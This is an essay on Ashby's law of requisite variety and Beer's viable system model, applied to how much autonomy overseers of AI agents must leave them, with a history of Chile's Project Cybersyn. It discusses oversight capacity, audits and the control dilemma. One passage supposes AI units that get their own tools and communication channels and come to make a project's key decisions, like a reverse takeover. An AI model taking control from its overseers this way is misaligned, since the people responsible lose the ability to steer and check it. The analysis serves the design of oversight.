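# How much autonomy overseers must leave to AI units: Stafford Beer's recursion principle and the trade-off between autonomy and cohesion

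## Why an overseer cannot decide everything

Cybernetics is the study of regulation, or how an animal, a machine or an organisation keeps important variables within bounds while its surroundings change. The field took shape in the 1940s, and two British writers, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and the management consultant Stafford Beer, later worked out what it implies for anyone controlling something much bigger than themselves. AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps and choose most of those steps themselves. One person can be answerable for dozens of them at once, and Ashby's and Beer's results bear on how much that person can decide.

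Suppose an overseer answers for fifty agents that write software, and each agent makes one choice a minute that is worth reviewing: which library to use, whether a failing test matters, whether to delete an old file. Over an eight-hour day, the agents make 24,000 such choices. If she spends a minute on each and does nothing else, she can review 480, or 2 per cent. The rest are left to the agents or to a rule, or nobody decides them. These numbers are invented, and better tools would let her review more. But Ashby showed that an overseer of fixed capacity faces a limit that she cannot remove by rearranging her day, and a very small table is enough to derive it.

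### Counting variety

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable elements in a set. A row of twelve letters that contains only a, b and c has a variety of three. A system's variety is the number of distinguishable states it can be in.

The number of states counted depends on the observer. In one of Ashby's examples, a semaphore has two arms that can each take eight positions, giving 64 combinations. An observer too far away to tell which arm is which can distinguish only 36. Someone who reads one-line summaries of what her agents did is similarly unable to tell some of their actions apart.

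The number of states grows quickly, so it is usually easier to take its base-2 logarithm and count in bits. A pack of 52 cards has a variety of 5.7 bits. A farmer who can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) and a wife who can tell only their sex (1 bit) can together distinguish sixteen kinds (4 bits). Adding bits works when the components vary independently, but often they don't. British traffic lights have three lamps and so eight conceivable patterns, but they show only four. Ashby called such a reduction a constraint, and constraints are valuable to an overseer.

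### Ashby's law from a small table

Ashby set up the problem as a game. A disturbance arrives in one of three forms. The regulator sees which one and picks one of three responses, and a table gives the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If the target is outcome a, the regulator responds to disturbance 1 with β, to 2 with α and to 3 with γ, and gets a every time. It could force b or c just as reliably.

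Without response γ, the regulator can still get outcome a against disturbances 1 and 2, but disturbance 3 produces b or c whatever the regulator does. With only α left, the three disturbances produce three different outcomes, and the regulator cannot influence which one occurs.

The general result requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column, as is true of this table, so keeping the outcome the same takes a different response to each disturbance. In a table with r rows (disturbances) and c columns (responses), each outcome can therefore appear at most c times. The regulator has to accept one outcome from each of the r rows, so there must be at least r/c different outcomes among them. With nine disturbances and three responses, the regulator can't get fewer than three different outcomes.

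In bits the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator)

If a regulator has 8 responses (3 bits) to 64 possible disturbances (6 bits), at least 3 bits of variety get through, which means at least eight different outcomes where one was wanted. This follows from the law of requisite variety, which Ashby shortened to "variety can destroy variety".

A regulator needs fewer responses when its surroundings make several disturbances lead to the same outcome without its intervention. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, represents this with a buffering term K, which is subtracted along with the regulator's variety on the right-hand side of the inequality. A sealed test environment is one such buffer. An agent inside it cannot reach live customer data, so a hundred different mistakes all end in the same harmless error.

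The law is a fact about rectangular tables. As Ashby pointed out, it doesn't depend on experiment, and no invention will overturn it. But the law alone isn't enough to tell whether a particular overseer is short of variety. Someone has to count the disturbances and the responses, and decide which outcomes are acceptable.

When the variety an overseer faces can be measured, it can far exceed what the overseer can handle. In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each work eight hours a day at 60 letters a minute and 2 bits a letter, which brings him 576,000 bits a day, under 6 per cent of the 10 million he would need. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits. A regulator can't regulate more than it can take in and pass on, and the general's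 skill as a strategist doesn't change that limit.

Ashby applied the same reasoning to dictatorship. By the law of requisite variety, Hitler's personal power to regulate Germany amounted to "1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly described his control as total. Ashby added that this claim still had to be tested, and that its chief merit for the moment was its exactness.

### Reducing what comes in, amplifying what goes out

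An overseer who is short of variety can lower her standards and accept more kinds of outcome. To keep her standards, she must attenuate the variety she faces or amplify her own. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) draws both remedies directly from Ashby's law, and most working arrangements combine them.

Attenuation means reducing the information that reaches the overseer. In a school with 900 pupils, the office sends the head only the names of pupils who have missed three days running, instead of the full attendance registers. This reduces hundreds of facts a day to four or five, but the head loses whatever the filter drops. Beer gave the example of a factory that adds together the output of its three shifts for costing. No later calculation on the total can recover the separate figures. He thought this was acceptable as long as people made the choice deliberately and remembered they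 had made it.

Amplification works on what the overseer sends out. The same head writes one rule, that phones stay in bags during lessons, and forty teachers apply it in hundreds of situations she will never see. One rule can cover so many situations because the teachers supply the judgement it leaves out, such as whether a diabetic pupil may check a glucose reading on her phone. According to Beer, a map reference or a personal file can also be amplified, but an order to cut all costs by 10 per cent cannot.

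More information doesn't help an overseer who has only a few possible responses. Beer illustrated this with psychiatry, Ashby's own profession. Psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so the finer distinctions did little to help them manage the illnesses. A person who receives logs from fifty agents but can only approve or reject sends back one bit per decision, however detailed the logs are.

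Ashby seems not to have been fully persuaded by this use of his law. By Beer's account, he thought it applied to channels that carry information, and doubted that one could sensibly compare whole "blocks" of variety such as illnesses and treatments. His doubt has some merit, because engineers can measure the capacity of a channel, but nobody has a settled way to count the variety of an illness or a software project. In management, the law mostly shows which side has too little variety, and seldom how much it lacks.

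Both remedies leave some decisions to other people. When the office filters the registers, the office (or whoever wrote its rule) decides what deserves the head's attention. When teachers apply the phone rule, they decide the awkward cases. Somebody has to absorb the variety that the head doesn't handle, which means meeting each disturbance with a suitable response so that nobody higher up has to. The choices they make in doing so, by their own rules and without direction from above, are their autonomy. They must have some autonomy, whether or not the head is inclined to grant it, because there is more variety than the head can handle.

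The overseer's one real way out is to discover that the disturbances are less varied than they looked. If forty of the fifty agents have stopped because the same test server is down, one decision deals with all forty problems. Ashby regarded finding such constraints as a would-be regulator's only hope once her capacity is fixed and other methods have failed. This works only if a constraint exists and somebody finds it.

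### Beer's five functions

Beer came to these questions through his work as an army psychologist and later as production controller of a steelworks. In the army in 1947–48, he ran an experimental unit of 180 illiterate young soldiers and noticed that descriptions of the individual men seemed to fit the unit as a whole. Over some thirty years he developed the viable system model, using "viable" in its dictionary sense of "capable of independent existence". The model holds that any viable system, whether an organism or a state, needs five functions. A firm that makes paper at three plants can illustrate them.

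The plants are System One. They do the work the firm exists to do, and each copes with its own suppliers, breakdowns and local labour market. In Beer's model, every such operating unit is itself a viable system.

All three plants share a pulp contract and a fleet of lorries. System Two is the coordination that prevents conflicts over these resources, for instance a shared delivery timetable. It does not dictate what the plants produce. Without it, the plants compete for resources, though each may be acting sensibly from its own point of view.

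An operations director carries out System Three, the running of the firm as it is today. She divides the budget among the plants, agrees targets with their managers and holds the managers to them. Since she knows the plants mostly through the managers' own reports, she also needs to check the plants directly, such as by an unannounced stock count. Beer calls this audit Three Star.

System Four is the work of looking outward and ahead. In the paper firm, a small planning team does this by asking whether customers are giving up printed invoices and what a new mill would cost.

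The board, System Five, settles what the firm is for and decides between the operations director, who wants to repair the old machines, and the planners, who want to replace them. Beer noticed that board members have usually been promoted from operations. When something goes wrong in a plant, they typically become absorbed in the problem they understand and don't return to the board's work. If the planners in System Four are also weak, nobody is left to plan. Beer compared such a firm to a cat without its higher brain, which can do little more than kick when prodded.

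Systems Two to Five make up the metasystem, the part of the firm that holds the plants together. Each is a function and needn't be a separate department. In a small business one person may perform all of them, and among AI agents a few lines of ordinary scheduling software could do the work of System Two.

### Systems inside systems

Beer's recursion principle is that, in a recursive organisation, "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". He compared this structure to Russian dolls.

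One level down from the paper firm, each plant has the same five functions. Its production lines are its System One. It also has a maintenance rota to keep the lines from needing the same fitters at once, a manager who runs daily operations, an engineer who reads about new machinery, and a settled idea of what sort of plant it is. One level up, the firm is itself an operating unit, perhaps of a holding company that also owns a printer and a packaging business. The holding company's directors oversee the firm as the firm's directors oversee the plants. Beer acknowledged that observers partly choose where to draw these boundaries. Any one system also belongs to many such chains, as the paper firm does by being part of a town's economy.

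An invented example shows how nesting helps an overseer. Suppose each of the three plants has four production lines, and each line can be in any of sixteen conditions that call for different handling (4 bits). If the lines vary independently, each plant has 16 bits of variety and the three together have 48, or about 280 trillion combinations. No head office can have a response ready for each. If each plant manager deals with the lines and reports only one of four overall conditions (2 bits), head office faces 6 bits, or 64 combinations, which it can manage. The plant managers have either absorbed the other 42 bits or let them affect the firm's results, and head office can't tell which from a report that all is well. Each plant manager faces 16 bits and likewise has to leave most of that to the people on the lines.

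Beer called the recursion principle a theorem, but it doesn't have the standing of Ashby's law. It is a claim about how systems that survive are built, and he conceded that there is no way of proving a model. He was confident in it because of the number and range of organisations that he and others had mapped on to it, though his own mappings were always done as paid consultancy. He answered the objection that badly structured organisations exist by saying that they may not survive for long. That may well be true, but it makes it hard to say what evidence would count against his claim. It is safer to treat recursion as a way of laying out an organisation so that the arithmetic of Ashby's law can be done at every level, and to check in particular cases whether it describes what happens.

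A person with fifty agents can group them into units, put overseers (people or other AI systems) over the units, and look only at what those overseers pass up. In this stacked oversight, people or AI systems at every level make choices that the level above doesn't see. Units left entirely to themselves may stop serving the whole, so Beer wrote rules for sharing control between a whole and its parts. One question is how much overseers have to leave to the units and how much they can hold back for cohesion. Another is what kind of problem this creates when the units are AI. A plant manager has a career and a reputation in the town, and people have long experience of judging managers. With an AI unit, the people responsible have to rely on alignment wherever they have stopped looking, meaning that the unit's own choices must serve what they intend.

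## Beer's rules for sharing control between a whole and its parts

Beer set out his rules for viable systems in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), where he tried to build the model from first principles. Ten years later he reprinted them as a one-page glossary of two aphorisms, four principles, a theorem, three axioms and a law. The theorem, the first axiom and the law deal with how a whole and its parts divide control. Beer worded them tersely, so they need some explanation.

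### The theorem, the axioms and the law

The recursive system theorem is the rule that viable systems nest like Russian dolls. In *The Falcondale Collection*, a series of talks from 1994, Beer drew two practical lessons from it. He said that anyone studying one level should also look at the levels directly above and below, and that a level is more than the sum of the levels beneath it. He illustrated the second lesson with an insurance group that had companies in Canada, the United States, England and Hong Kong. The Canadian managers may wonder about an extra office in Saskatchewan, but nobody in the four companies has reason to ask whether the group should start up in Borneo. Pooling everything the four companies know would still not give a picture of the group's surroundings. Similarly, a person with fifty coding agents doesn't get a view of the whole project by combining their summaries.

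Beer drew each operating unit on a horizontal line that runs from its own part of the outside world, through its work, to its manager. Vertical lines join the units to one another and to the metasystem. His first axiom of management is that, within a single level, the horizontal variety of all the units together equals the variety on six vertical "components of corporate cohesion". So the more different things the units do to cope with their own surroundings, the more there must be to hold them together. If the three paper plants each start setting their own prices and choosing their own customers, the firm will need more coordination or more supervision. Otherwise the plants will restrain one another more crudely, by fighting over the same customers.

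The other two axioms extend the balance to the top of the firm. Under the second axiom, the variety that the first leaves with the operations director (System Three) equals the variety of the planners (System Four). Under the third, the board (System Five) absorbs any variety those two leave over.

Under the law of cohesion, the amount of the operating units' variety that the upper level's System Three can access equals the total variety that the units' own metasystems handle. The paper firm's figures from earlier fit this law, since the operations director could access 6 of the plants' 48 bits and the three plant managers passed on exactly 6. According to Beer, the same equality holds for every pair of adjacent levels.

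### Six channels that hold the units together

The six vertical components in the first axiom are channels through which the units affect one another or the metasystem affects them. In *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985), a workbook for managers, Beer told readers where to find these channels on his charts.

| Channel in Beer's 1985 text | An example from the paper firm |
|---|---|
| System Two | The delivery timetable for the shared lorries |
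| System Three Star | The unannounced stock count |
| Two command channels | The operations director's orders, and her bargain with each plant over its budget |
| Loops between operations | One plant's offcuts are another plant's raw material |
| Connections through the environment | Two plants sell to the same printer |

Beer did not say there how the two command channels differ. The VSM Test's *Viable System Model*, a later checklist, divides them into intervention and resource allocation. Another account treats System Three's commands as one channel and reaches six by including the "algedonic" signal (from the Greek for pain and pleasure), an alarm that travels up through the levels when a unit is in serious trouble. In 1994 Beer admitted to his class that he had announced six lines the day before but found only five, because he had forgotten System Two.

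This hardly matters when sketching an organisation, but it matters more for the first axiom. One side of that axiom's equation is a sum over the six, so counting an alarm instead of a budget gives a different total.

The channels also differ in how much autonomy they take from the units. Beer's example was a steelworks, where each department feeds the next. One manager wants a steady 10 tonnes of steel an hour, but the department that supplies him has other customers and proposes to deliver it all on Friday afternoon. The two managers clash even though both are doing their jobs properly. Beer became production controller of such a works at twenty-three, and its veteran managers weren't going to take orders from him. But they could see that somebody had to sort out these conflicts, and he found that if he presented the planning as a service, nobody felt that it infringed their autonomy. A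 school timetable works the same way, and Beer said he had never met a teacher who felt victimised by it. He put railway signals on the command line instead, because a driver who ignores one may crash.

A lock that stops two AI agents from editing the same file at once coordinates them the way a timetable does, leaving each agent free to decide what to write. An instruction about what to write is a command, and each one uses some of the overseer's limited capacity.

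Some of Beer's followers hoped to do without commands. Walker (1998), in *The Viable Systems Model*, a guide for cooperatives, recalls working at a British cooperative where about 35 people tried to run everything from one weekly meeting, which had become chaotic. He asked Beer whether the model ever required authority and obedience, and Beer said it did not. That seems inconsistent with two of the model's six channels being command channels. Beer may have meant that orders should be a last resort, since he also told Walker that managerial authority was a crude solution that only looked easy in the short term.

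### As much autonomy as the whole can stand

Beer had little patience with the usual argument over centralising and decentralising. In forty years he had watched large institutions hire consultants who told them to decentralise, then others who told them to centralise again. He preferred to compare the problem to breathing. People listening to a lecture can't also remember to breathe, so the body does it without them. But someone who sees her bus about to leave gulps in air and runs for it, overriding the system's autonomy for a minute and for a good reason. He thought most troubles in industry came from managers who intervened without such a reason, or without understanding what their intervention would do.

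In *Stafford Beer*, a short page of notes, Corfield (2023) says that a viable system should develop maximum autonomy in its parts, where maximum means "short of threatening the integrity of the whole". Corfield heads this "Law of Inter-recursive Cohesion" but doesn't name the work it comes from. The heading suggests Beer's 1979 law of cohesion, but that law is an equation between levels and includes neither a maximum nor a threat to the whole. Beer's 1994 talks are a firmer source for the idea, because there he explained the law as a rule that one restricts variety as far as the identity of the system requires "and no more". In 1989 he had written that autonomy was a precisely defined term in his model and did not mean "zero interference". So the idea is Beer's, though the wording may be somebody's paraphrase.

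The equation and the maxim are also different kinds of rule. The equation describes what passes between two levels, however much or little that is, and it would balance in a prison as well as in a cooperative. The maxim, that managers should restrict the units no more than they must, adds a judgement about waste and perhaps about freedom that doesn't follow from the equation. In *Brain of the Firm*, first published in 1972, Beer had similarly claimed that nobody can organise things "down to the last iota", and that nobody should want to where people are concerned.

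Beer concluded from the maxim that managers should push each decision down to the most junior level that can take it satisfactorily. That depends on whether the people there have the information they need. If they lack it, the decision has to rise. He added that in practice decisions often rise for worse reasons, such as nobody below wanting the blame. The rule also applies quite well to AI agents. An agent repairing a failing test has the code in front of it and can usually decide for itself. The same agent, asked to clear out old customer records, may not know that a contract requires the firm to keep them for seven years.

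The maxim doesn't settle who judges whether something threatens the whole. Beer accepted that observers disagree about what a system is for. He wrote that the biggest confusion of his career was over the purpose of a health system, because there were as many answers as there were interests involved. Yet critics complain that his model neglects conflicts of interest, and this complaint applies especially to the maxim, since whoever defines the threat can justify almost any restriction. Political readings of cybernetics therefore differ. Swann's *Towards an anarchist cybernetics* reports that critics have attacked the field as technocratic and given to top-down planning, but argues that Beer's version can enrich anarchist ideas about organisation.

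### Twenty units and one overseer

The maxim sets an upper limit on the units' autonomy. There is also a lower limit under Ashby's law, because an overseer must leave to the units whatever she can't handle herself. The following arithmetic is an invented example, not one of Beer's.

Suppose each of twenty units faces 10 bits of disturbance an hour, meaning one of 1,024 possible situations, each of which needs different handling. The disturbances are independent, so they total 200 bits an hour. A single overseer can send out 40 bits an hour. Divided evenly, that is 2 bits per unit, enough to pick one of four instructions. Each instruction still leaves the unit 256 possibilities, or 8 bits, to sort out for itself. The overseer therefore handles 20 per cent of the disturbance and leaves the other 80 per cent to the units.

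She now appoints four middle overseers. Each directs five units and, like her, can send 40 bits an hour. Each unit now receives 8 bits of direction instead of 2, and has only 2 bits left to absorb. The top overseer still sends 40 bits an hour, 10 to each middle overseer, which comes to 2 bits for each unit. Supervision looks much tighter to someone watching the units because the middle overseers choose the other 6 bits that each unit receives.

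| Who settles the 200 bits | One overseer | With four middle overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer at the top | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
| Middle overseers | none | 120 (60%) |
| Units | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) |

Stacking changes who holds the other 80 per cent but doesn't change the share held by the person at the top. Even if the middle overseers had 50 bits each, enough to direct the units completely, she would still account for 40 of the 200 bits. Her share can shrink, though, if they pass her instructions on badly.

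The result depends on the assumptions, especially that the disturbances have no shared structure. If a single fault hit all twenty units in the same way, the disturbance would total only 10 bits for the hour, and she could handle it with 30 bits to spare. The example also leaves out standing rules and training, which guide the units without new instructions each hour, and it assumes that she learns enough about each unit to send the right 2 bits. Finally, it counts only commands as limits on a unit's choices, but a timetable or a shared supplier may also settle some of the 8 bits that the unit absorbs.

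The 20 per cent of variety that the overseer can control need not be 20 per cent of what matters, either. She could use all 40 bits on four units, deciding everything for them and nothing for the other sixteen. Or she could ignore routine work and keep her capacity for actions that nobody can undo. Ashby's law limits how many distinctions she can act on in an hour, but not which ones. A small share of control used on the decisions that matter most may be much more useful than a larger share spread evenly.

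The least autonomy an overseer must leave her units can exceed the most that cohesion allows. Suppose the twenty units will undo one another's work unless someone fixes 3 of each unit's 10 bits. Cohesion then allows each unit at most 7 bits of autonomy, but the overseer can fix only 40 of the required 60 bits an hour, so she must leave each unit at least 8. She could cut the number of units to thirteen, or put the units in surroundings where more of their mistakes are harmless. She could also leave the missing 20 bits to middle overseers, but then the group holds together only if they choose well. Beer's maxim doesn't help her choose among these options, because it assumes that whoever is responsible for cohesion has the capacity to secure it.

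### The control dilemma

Raúl Espejo, who worked with Beer in Chile and later taught the model at Aston University, described a trap he called the control dilemma. A manager who knows she is short of capacity feels she is losing touch and is likely to demand more reports. The units write them in time they would otherwise have spent dealing with disturbances, so more disturbances get past them and results worsen. The manager also has more to read, so she feels even less in control and demands more reports.

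The twenty units show how large the effect could be. Suppose each unit can absorb exactly the 8 bits an hour that the single overseer leaves it, and the new reports take up a tenth of that capacity. Each unit then absorbs 7.2 bits an hour, and 16 bits an hour go unhandled across all twenty, equal to two-fifths of everything the overseer can send.

The dilemma is an argument about how managers tend to behave, and it won't hold everywhere. A report that gives the manager something to act on may well be worth the time it takes. AI agents also weaken the first half of the dilemma, because an agent can produce a report in seconds, or a separate program can compile one from its logs. The second half remains, since a person reads no faster than before and will probably receive more reports when they take no effort to write.

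Espejo and Gill, in *The Viable System Model as a Framework for Understanding Organizations*, propose solving this problem through coordination and occasional direct checks on the units. They define coordination as mutual adjustment among the units, and they object to managers who use the word as a euphemism for giving orders. Units that share standards and communicate with one another need less control from above. Managers still give orders and units still report to them, but orders should be exceptional, and well-designed reports should mainly cover exceptions.

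The direct look is Beer's Three Star audit. Espejo and Gill attach conditions to it. The checks must be sporadic, so that nobody can prepare for them, and infrequent, so that they don't undermine the unit's own manager. Everyone should know that they happen. Each level should check only the level directly below it. A chief executive who skips levels to investigate the shop floor faces more complexity than he can cope with, and implies that trust has broken down at every level in between.

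Both parts of the remedy make sense in terms of variety. Coordination keeps the units from disturbing one another, which leaves less for anyone to direct. An audit gives the manager a lot of detail about one unit instead of a little about all twenty, so she has some idea of what the routine reports leave out.

The conditions on audit carry over to AI less evenly. Checks are infrequent partly out of respect for a human manager's standing. An AI unit may have no such standing to protect, so an overseer could audit it as often as she had time to read the results. The rule about adjacent levels has a sounder basis, because anyone who skips the middle levels has to deal with all the variety that those levels exist to absorb. But in its strict form, the rule would prevent a person from ever inspecting agents that work under an AI overseer. That seems too restrictive when she has reason to check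 the AI overseer's reports.

### What happens to a firm after a takeover

Beer used company takeovers to illustrate what goes wrong when a whole takes the wrong amount of variety from a part. He observed that buyers always promise the firm they have bought that it will keep its individuality and autonomy. They often believe this, since they have paid for its reputation and people. Beer called the promise "poppycock", because once the firm is an operating unit of a larger one, the links between the two levels inevitably take up some of its variety. For instance, it has to fit its budget to the group's calendar and stop bidding against its sister companies. Under the law of cohesion, a firm can avoid any such loss only by staying outside the group.

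Beer also warned the buyer who keeps the promise. A parent that leaves all of a new subsidiary's variety intact, or gives too much to an old one, is "very likely" to face a reverse takeover bid, in which the subsidiary gains control of the parent. Beer gave no count of cases to support "very likely", but the reasoning is easy to follow. Such a subsidiary still has a complete metasystem of its own, including planners and an idea of its purpose, and little besides ownership ties it to the parent.

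A buyer can also make the opposite mistake and take too much away from a subsidiary. Beer reprinted with approval a 1983 article from the journal *Brain and Strategy*, which warned that removing any of the five functions from a subsidiary, for example by taking away its sales department or its freedom to invest its surplus cash, may destroy its ability to operate. Between the two mistakes is a range in which the subsidiary can run itself but not the parent. Beer gave no method for finding this range, and it may be narrow when the whole depends heavily on one part. He had known businesses that failed because they lost one man who accounted for 85 per cent of sales.

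An overseer of AI units could leave them too little autonomy or too much. If she has to approve every small choice, the units can do little more than a simple script could. If she lets them have their own tools, plans and means of communicating without any checks, they may end up making the important decisions about the project. This can happen without anyone intending it, because in Beer's account a reverse takeover requires only that a subsidiary have more variety than the parent has thought to absorb.

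### Laws, bookkeeping or advice

Beer gave his rules mathematical names, but not all of them have the standing those names suggest. The first axiom is the hardest to classify, because it could be a definition or a claim about the world. If vertical variety covers everything that narrows what the units do, including budgets, timetables and quarrels over customers, the two sides of the axiom balance by definition. No organisation could then break it, and an overseer would learn nothing about her own organisation from it. If somebody measured the two sides separately, the axiom could turn out to be false, but testing it would require an agreed way of counting variety. Beer's wording is also ambiguous, since the variety "disposed" by the units could mean the variety available to them or the variety they have got rid of.

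Beer mixed fact and advice, sometimes within one sentence. His first principle of organisation is that the varieties of managers, operations and surroundings "tend to equate", and that people should design them to do so with the least damage to people and the least cost. The axioms are probably best read the same way, as both fact and advice. Some balance will come about whatever anyone does, and the advice is meant to help people reach a less painful one. A steelworks with too few planners, for example, reaches a balance through late deliveries and idle furnaces.

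People often told Beer that Ashby's law of requisite variety was a tautology, and he replied that all mathematics is either tautologous or wrong. When others called it a truism, he asked why managers constantly acted as if it were false. These replies are a good defence of the law, which is itself mathematics, but they don't defend the axioms. The axioms equate quantities in real organisations, and mathematics can't settle whether those quantities are equal in a given firm.

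Beer's examples of managers ignoring the law have a related weakness. He wrote that police procedures lack the variety to suppress crime and that the Finance Act lacks the variety to stop tax evasion. He may be right about both, but if the only sign of a shortage of variety is that crime and evasion continue, the law explains nothing. It becomes informative when someone can see the shortage beforehand, as at a steelworks he described, where three men with a planning board and no computers did the production planning.

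In 1985 Beer was confident that variety could be measured. He called requisite variety "the quantifiable unit" of his analysis, and one of his aphorisms was, in effect, that one can calculate the variety of a black box without opening it. This is true for simple devices. An agent that can issue any of sixteen commands has 4 bits of variety per command, whatever goes on inside it. Measuring a whole organisation is harder, since Beer reckoned that his diagram of one contains thousands of loops, each with varieties to balance. By 1994 he was telling his class that they had got "well away from" counting states, and that an experienced observer could see when a department was hopelessly outmatched. He recommended detailed analysis only for a loop that kept going wrong.

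Berrisford raises a more basic difficulty in *Clemson's ideas*, a critical review of 22 supposed laws of management cybernetics. Ashby allowed that different observers may pick out different systems in the same organisation, so it is a mistake to treat the organisation as one system. If Berrisford is right, two careful observers could arrive at different varieties for the same firm without either being wrong. This would not have troubled Beer much, since he wrote in 1985 that no interpretation of his model was "correct", only more or less useful, although he thought some were definitely wrong. Espejo and Gill likewise call the model a framework for thinking and warn against applying it mechanically.

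The axioms and the law of cohesion are therefore closer to design advice than to physics. The minimum level of autonomy is better supported, because it depends only on Ashby's law and rough estimates of how many decisions the units face and how many the overseer can make. People who oversee AI agents can estimate both better than Beer's managers could, since software can log every action an agent takes and every instruction it receives. They still have to decide which differences between actions are worth counting, because a log of 24,000 actions may contain 24,000 distinct events, or three kinds of event that matter and many that don't.

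## Chile's state industries, 1971–1973

From November 1971 until September 1973, Beer advised the Chilean government on Project Cybersyn, a system for managing the firms that the state had taken over. The project gave him the chance to try his rules on most of the country's industry. Under his guidance, a Chilean team modelled the nationalised factories and set up a network to carry economic data between them and the government, as Medina recounts in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006). Beer later called Cybersyn the most significant application of his model. It is probably still the largest attempt to determine, level by level, how much the parts of an organisation should decide for themselves.

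### More firms than the government could manage

Chileans elected Salvador Allende, a socialist, as president in 1970. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. But according to Medina, fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in his first year had been on the government's list of firms to take over. Workers sometimes seized their factories against Allende's wishes.

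The government sent in managers called interventors to run the firms. It shared these posts equally among the political parties, whether or not each party had enough competent people. Some interventors did the job well, but others were unqualified or corrupt. In some firms, the workers refused to listen to a manager from a party other than their own, and it took party meetings and negotiations to resolve the dispute. So problems in a plant could already reach the top through party offices, which Beer's charts did not include.

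The new firms came under CORFO, the state development corporation. One of its senior managers, Fernando Flores, was 28 and had learned cybernetics as a student while working in Chile for a consultancy that Beer headed. He wrote to Beer in July 1971 to ask for advice. Beer replied that he would give up any of his retainer contracts to help, as Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn*. Beer reached Santiago on 4 November and explained a plan to Allende eight days later.

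Allende insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer came to System Five, the part of the model he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*", meaning the people. Metaphorum's *Cybersyn* (2019), a text by followers of Beer, quotes him as wanting both the benefits of synergy for the whole industry and more power for the workers. Allende's remark made clear whose purposes the system should serve, but it didn't give the people a way to make decisions at the level of System Five.

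### Plant, enterprise, sector, industry

According to Metaphorum, the team began by agreeing on the levels of recursion. In simplified form, there were four levels between the factory gate and the top of the state sector. The decisions in the table illustrate what Beer's principles would leave to each level.

| Level | Who answered for it | Decisions that belonged there |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Its manager and workers | How to deal with a breakdown or a late delivery |
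| Enterprise | The interventor | How to divide orders among its plants |
| Sector | An industrial committee | Which enterprise gets a scarce raw material first |
| All state industry | CORFO | Where to invest, and which sectors come first |

Each level was supposed to be a viable system with its own five functions. Espejo, the project's operations director, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) how hard this was to apply. The team had to work out whether an enterprise's finance department was an operating unit in its own right, and whether quality control belonged to System One, Three or Four. Sometimes it wasn't sure whether it was discussing a sector or a plant within an enterprise. Beer had brought the manuscript of *Brain of the Firm* with him, but it didn't answer these questions, so the team either asked him or worked out the answers itself.

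How the team classified each department affected who had autonomy. A finance department that counts as an operating unit has a claim to run itself, while one that counts as part of the metasystem exists to serve or restrain the units that do the work. The team could not determine from the recursion principle which classification was right, and a different team might reasonably have drawn the levels differently.

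### From the factory to Santiago and back

Industrial engineers first drew a flowchart of each plant's operations with the quantities marked on it. According to Espejo, they then chose the indicators worth watching and agreed on them with managers and workers.

*Brain of the Firm* describes a way to compare very different activities on one scale, using three figures for each: its current output, what it could produce now with existing resources, and what it could produce if bottlenecks were removed. Suppose a cement works makes 60 tonnes a day but could make 80 if all went well, and 100 with a bigger kiln. Beer called the first ratio productivity (60/80, or 0.75) and the second latency (80/100, or 0.8). Multiplying them gives an overall performance of 0.6. The people at the works can usually deal with a drop in productivity, but raising low latency more often requires someone with an investment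 budget.

Plants were to send their figures every day by telex, a network of machines that type messages sent over telephone or radio links. Metaphorum reports that some remote factories had no telex and sent their figures by horse to the nearest telex machine. The messages went to CORFO in Santiago, which passed them to the National Computer Corporation for processing. The corporation had four mainframe computers, all in heavy demand, and could offer the project time on only one.

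A program called Cyberstride then checked whether each indicator had changed meaningfully. Factory figures go up and down all the time, so a bad day may mean nothing. The program used Bayesian forecasting, which gives each possible explanation a probability and revises it as new figures arrive. According to Medina, it could distinguish between a steady trend, an accelerating one, a sudden shift to a new level, and a temporary anomaly.

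A simplified example with invented numbers shows the idea. The cement works' productivity falls from 0.75 to 0.60 one Monday. From experience, the program gives a 90 per cent chance that this is a one-day anomaly and 10 per cent that something has broken for good. On Tuesday, the figure is again close to 0.60. A reading like that would come up 2 per cent of the time if the works had recovered and 50 per cent of the time if it hadn't. The chance of a lasting fault is now

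(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.74

A third bad reading on Wednesday raises it to 99 per cent. The program alerts the works after Tuesday's reading if the alert threshold is 70 per cent, or after Wednesday's if it is 95 per cent.

Only the exceptions were sent back, as reports to whoever was supposed to deal with them. This large-scale attenuation was meant to replace the thick printed reports, based on monthly or yearly data, that the government had been using. The team called the result "almost real time" because in practice data and reports took a few days to arrive.

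### How long a plant could keep a problem to itself

In Beer's design, the algedonic alarm worked by sending an exception report first to the level where the trouble was. That level had a fixed time to correct it. If the indicator hadn't recovered by then, the alert passed to the next level up, which had its own fixed time, and so on towards CORFO.

The waiting time works as a numerical setting for a plant's autonomy. If it is zero, every alert goes straight to the top and the plant does little more than report problems. If there is no time limit, nobody above the plant learns of its problems through alerts. In between, the effect depends on how quickly people fix things.

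To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the plants together receive 100 alerts a month and fix 60 per cent of the problems within two days, 85 per cent within five and 95 per cent within ten. Suppose also that enterprises and sectors do equally well with the problems that reach them.

| Waiting time at each level | Alerts that leave the plants each month | Alerts that reach CORFO each month | Days before CORFO hears |
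|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 40 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 5 days | 15 | 0.3 | 15 |
| 10 days | 5 | 0.01 | 30 |

Going from two days to five cuts CORFO's work by about 95 per cent, but a problem that nobody below can solve then takes 15 days to reach CORFO instead of six. The higher levels would probably fix a smaller share of problems than the plants do, since the easy ones never reach them, so more problems would reach CORFO than the table suggests.

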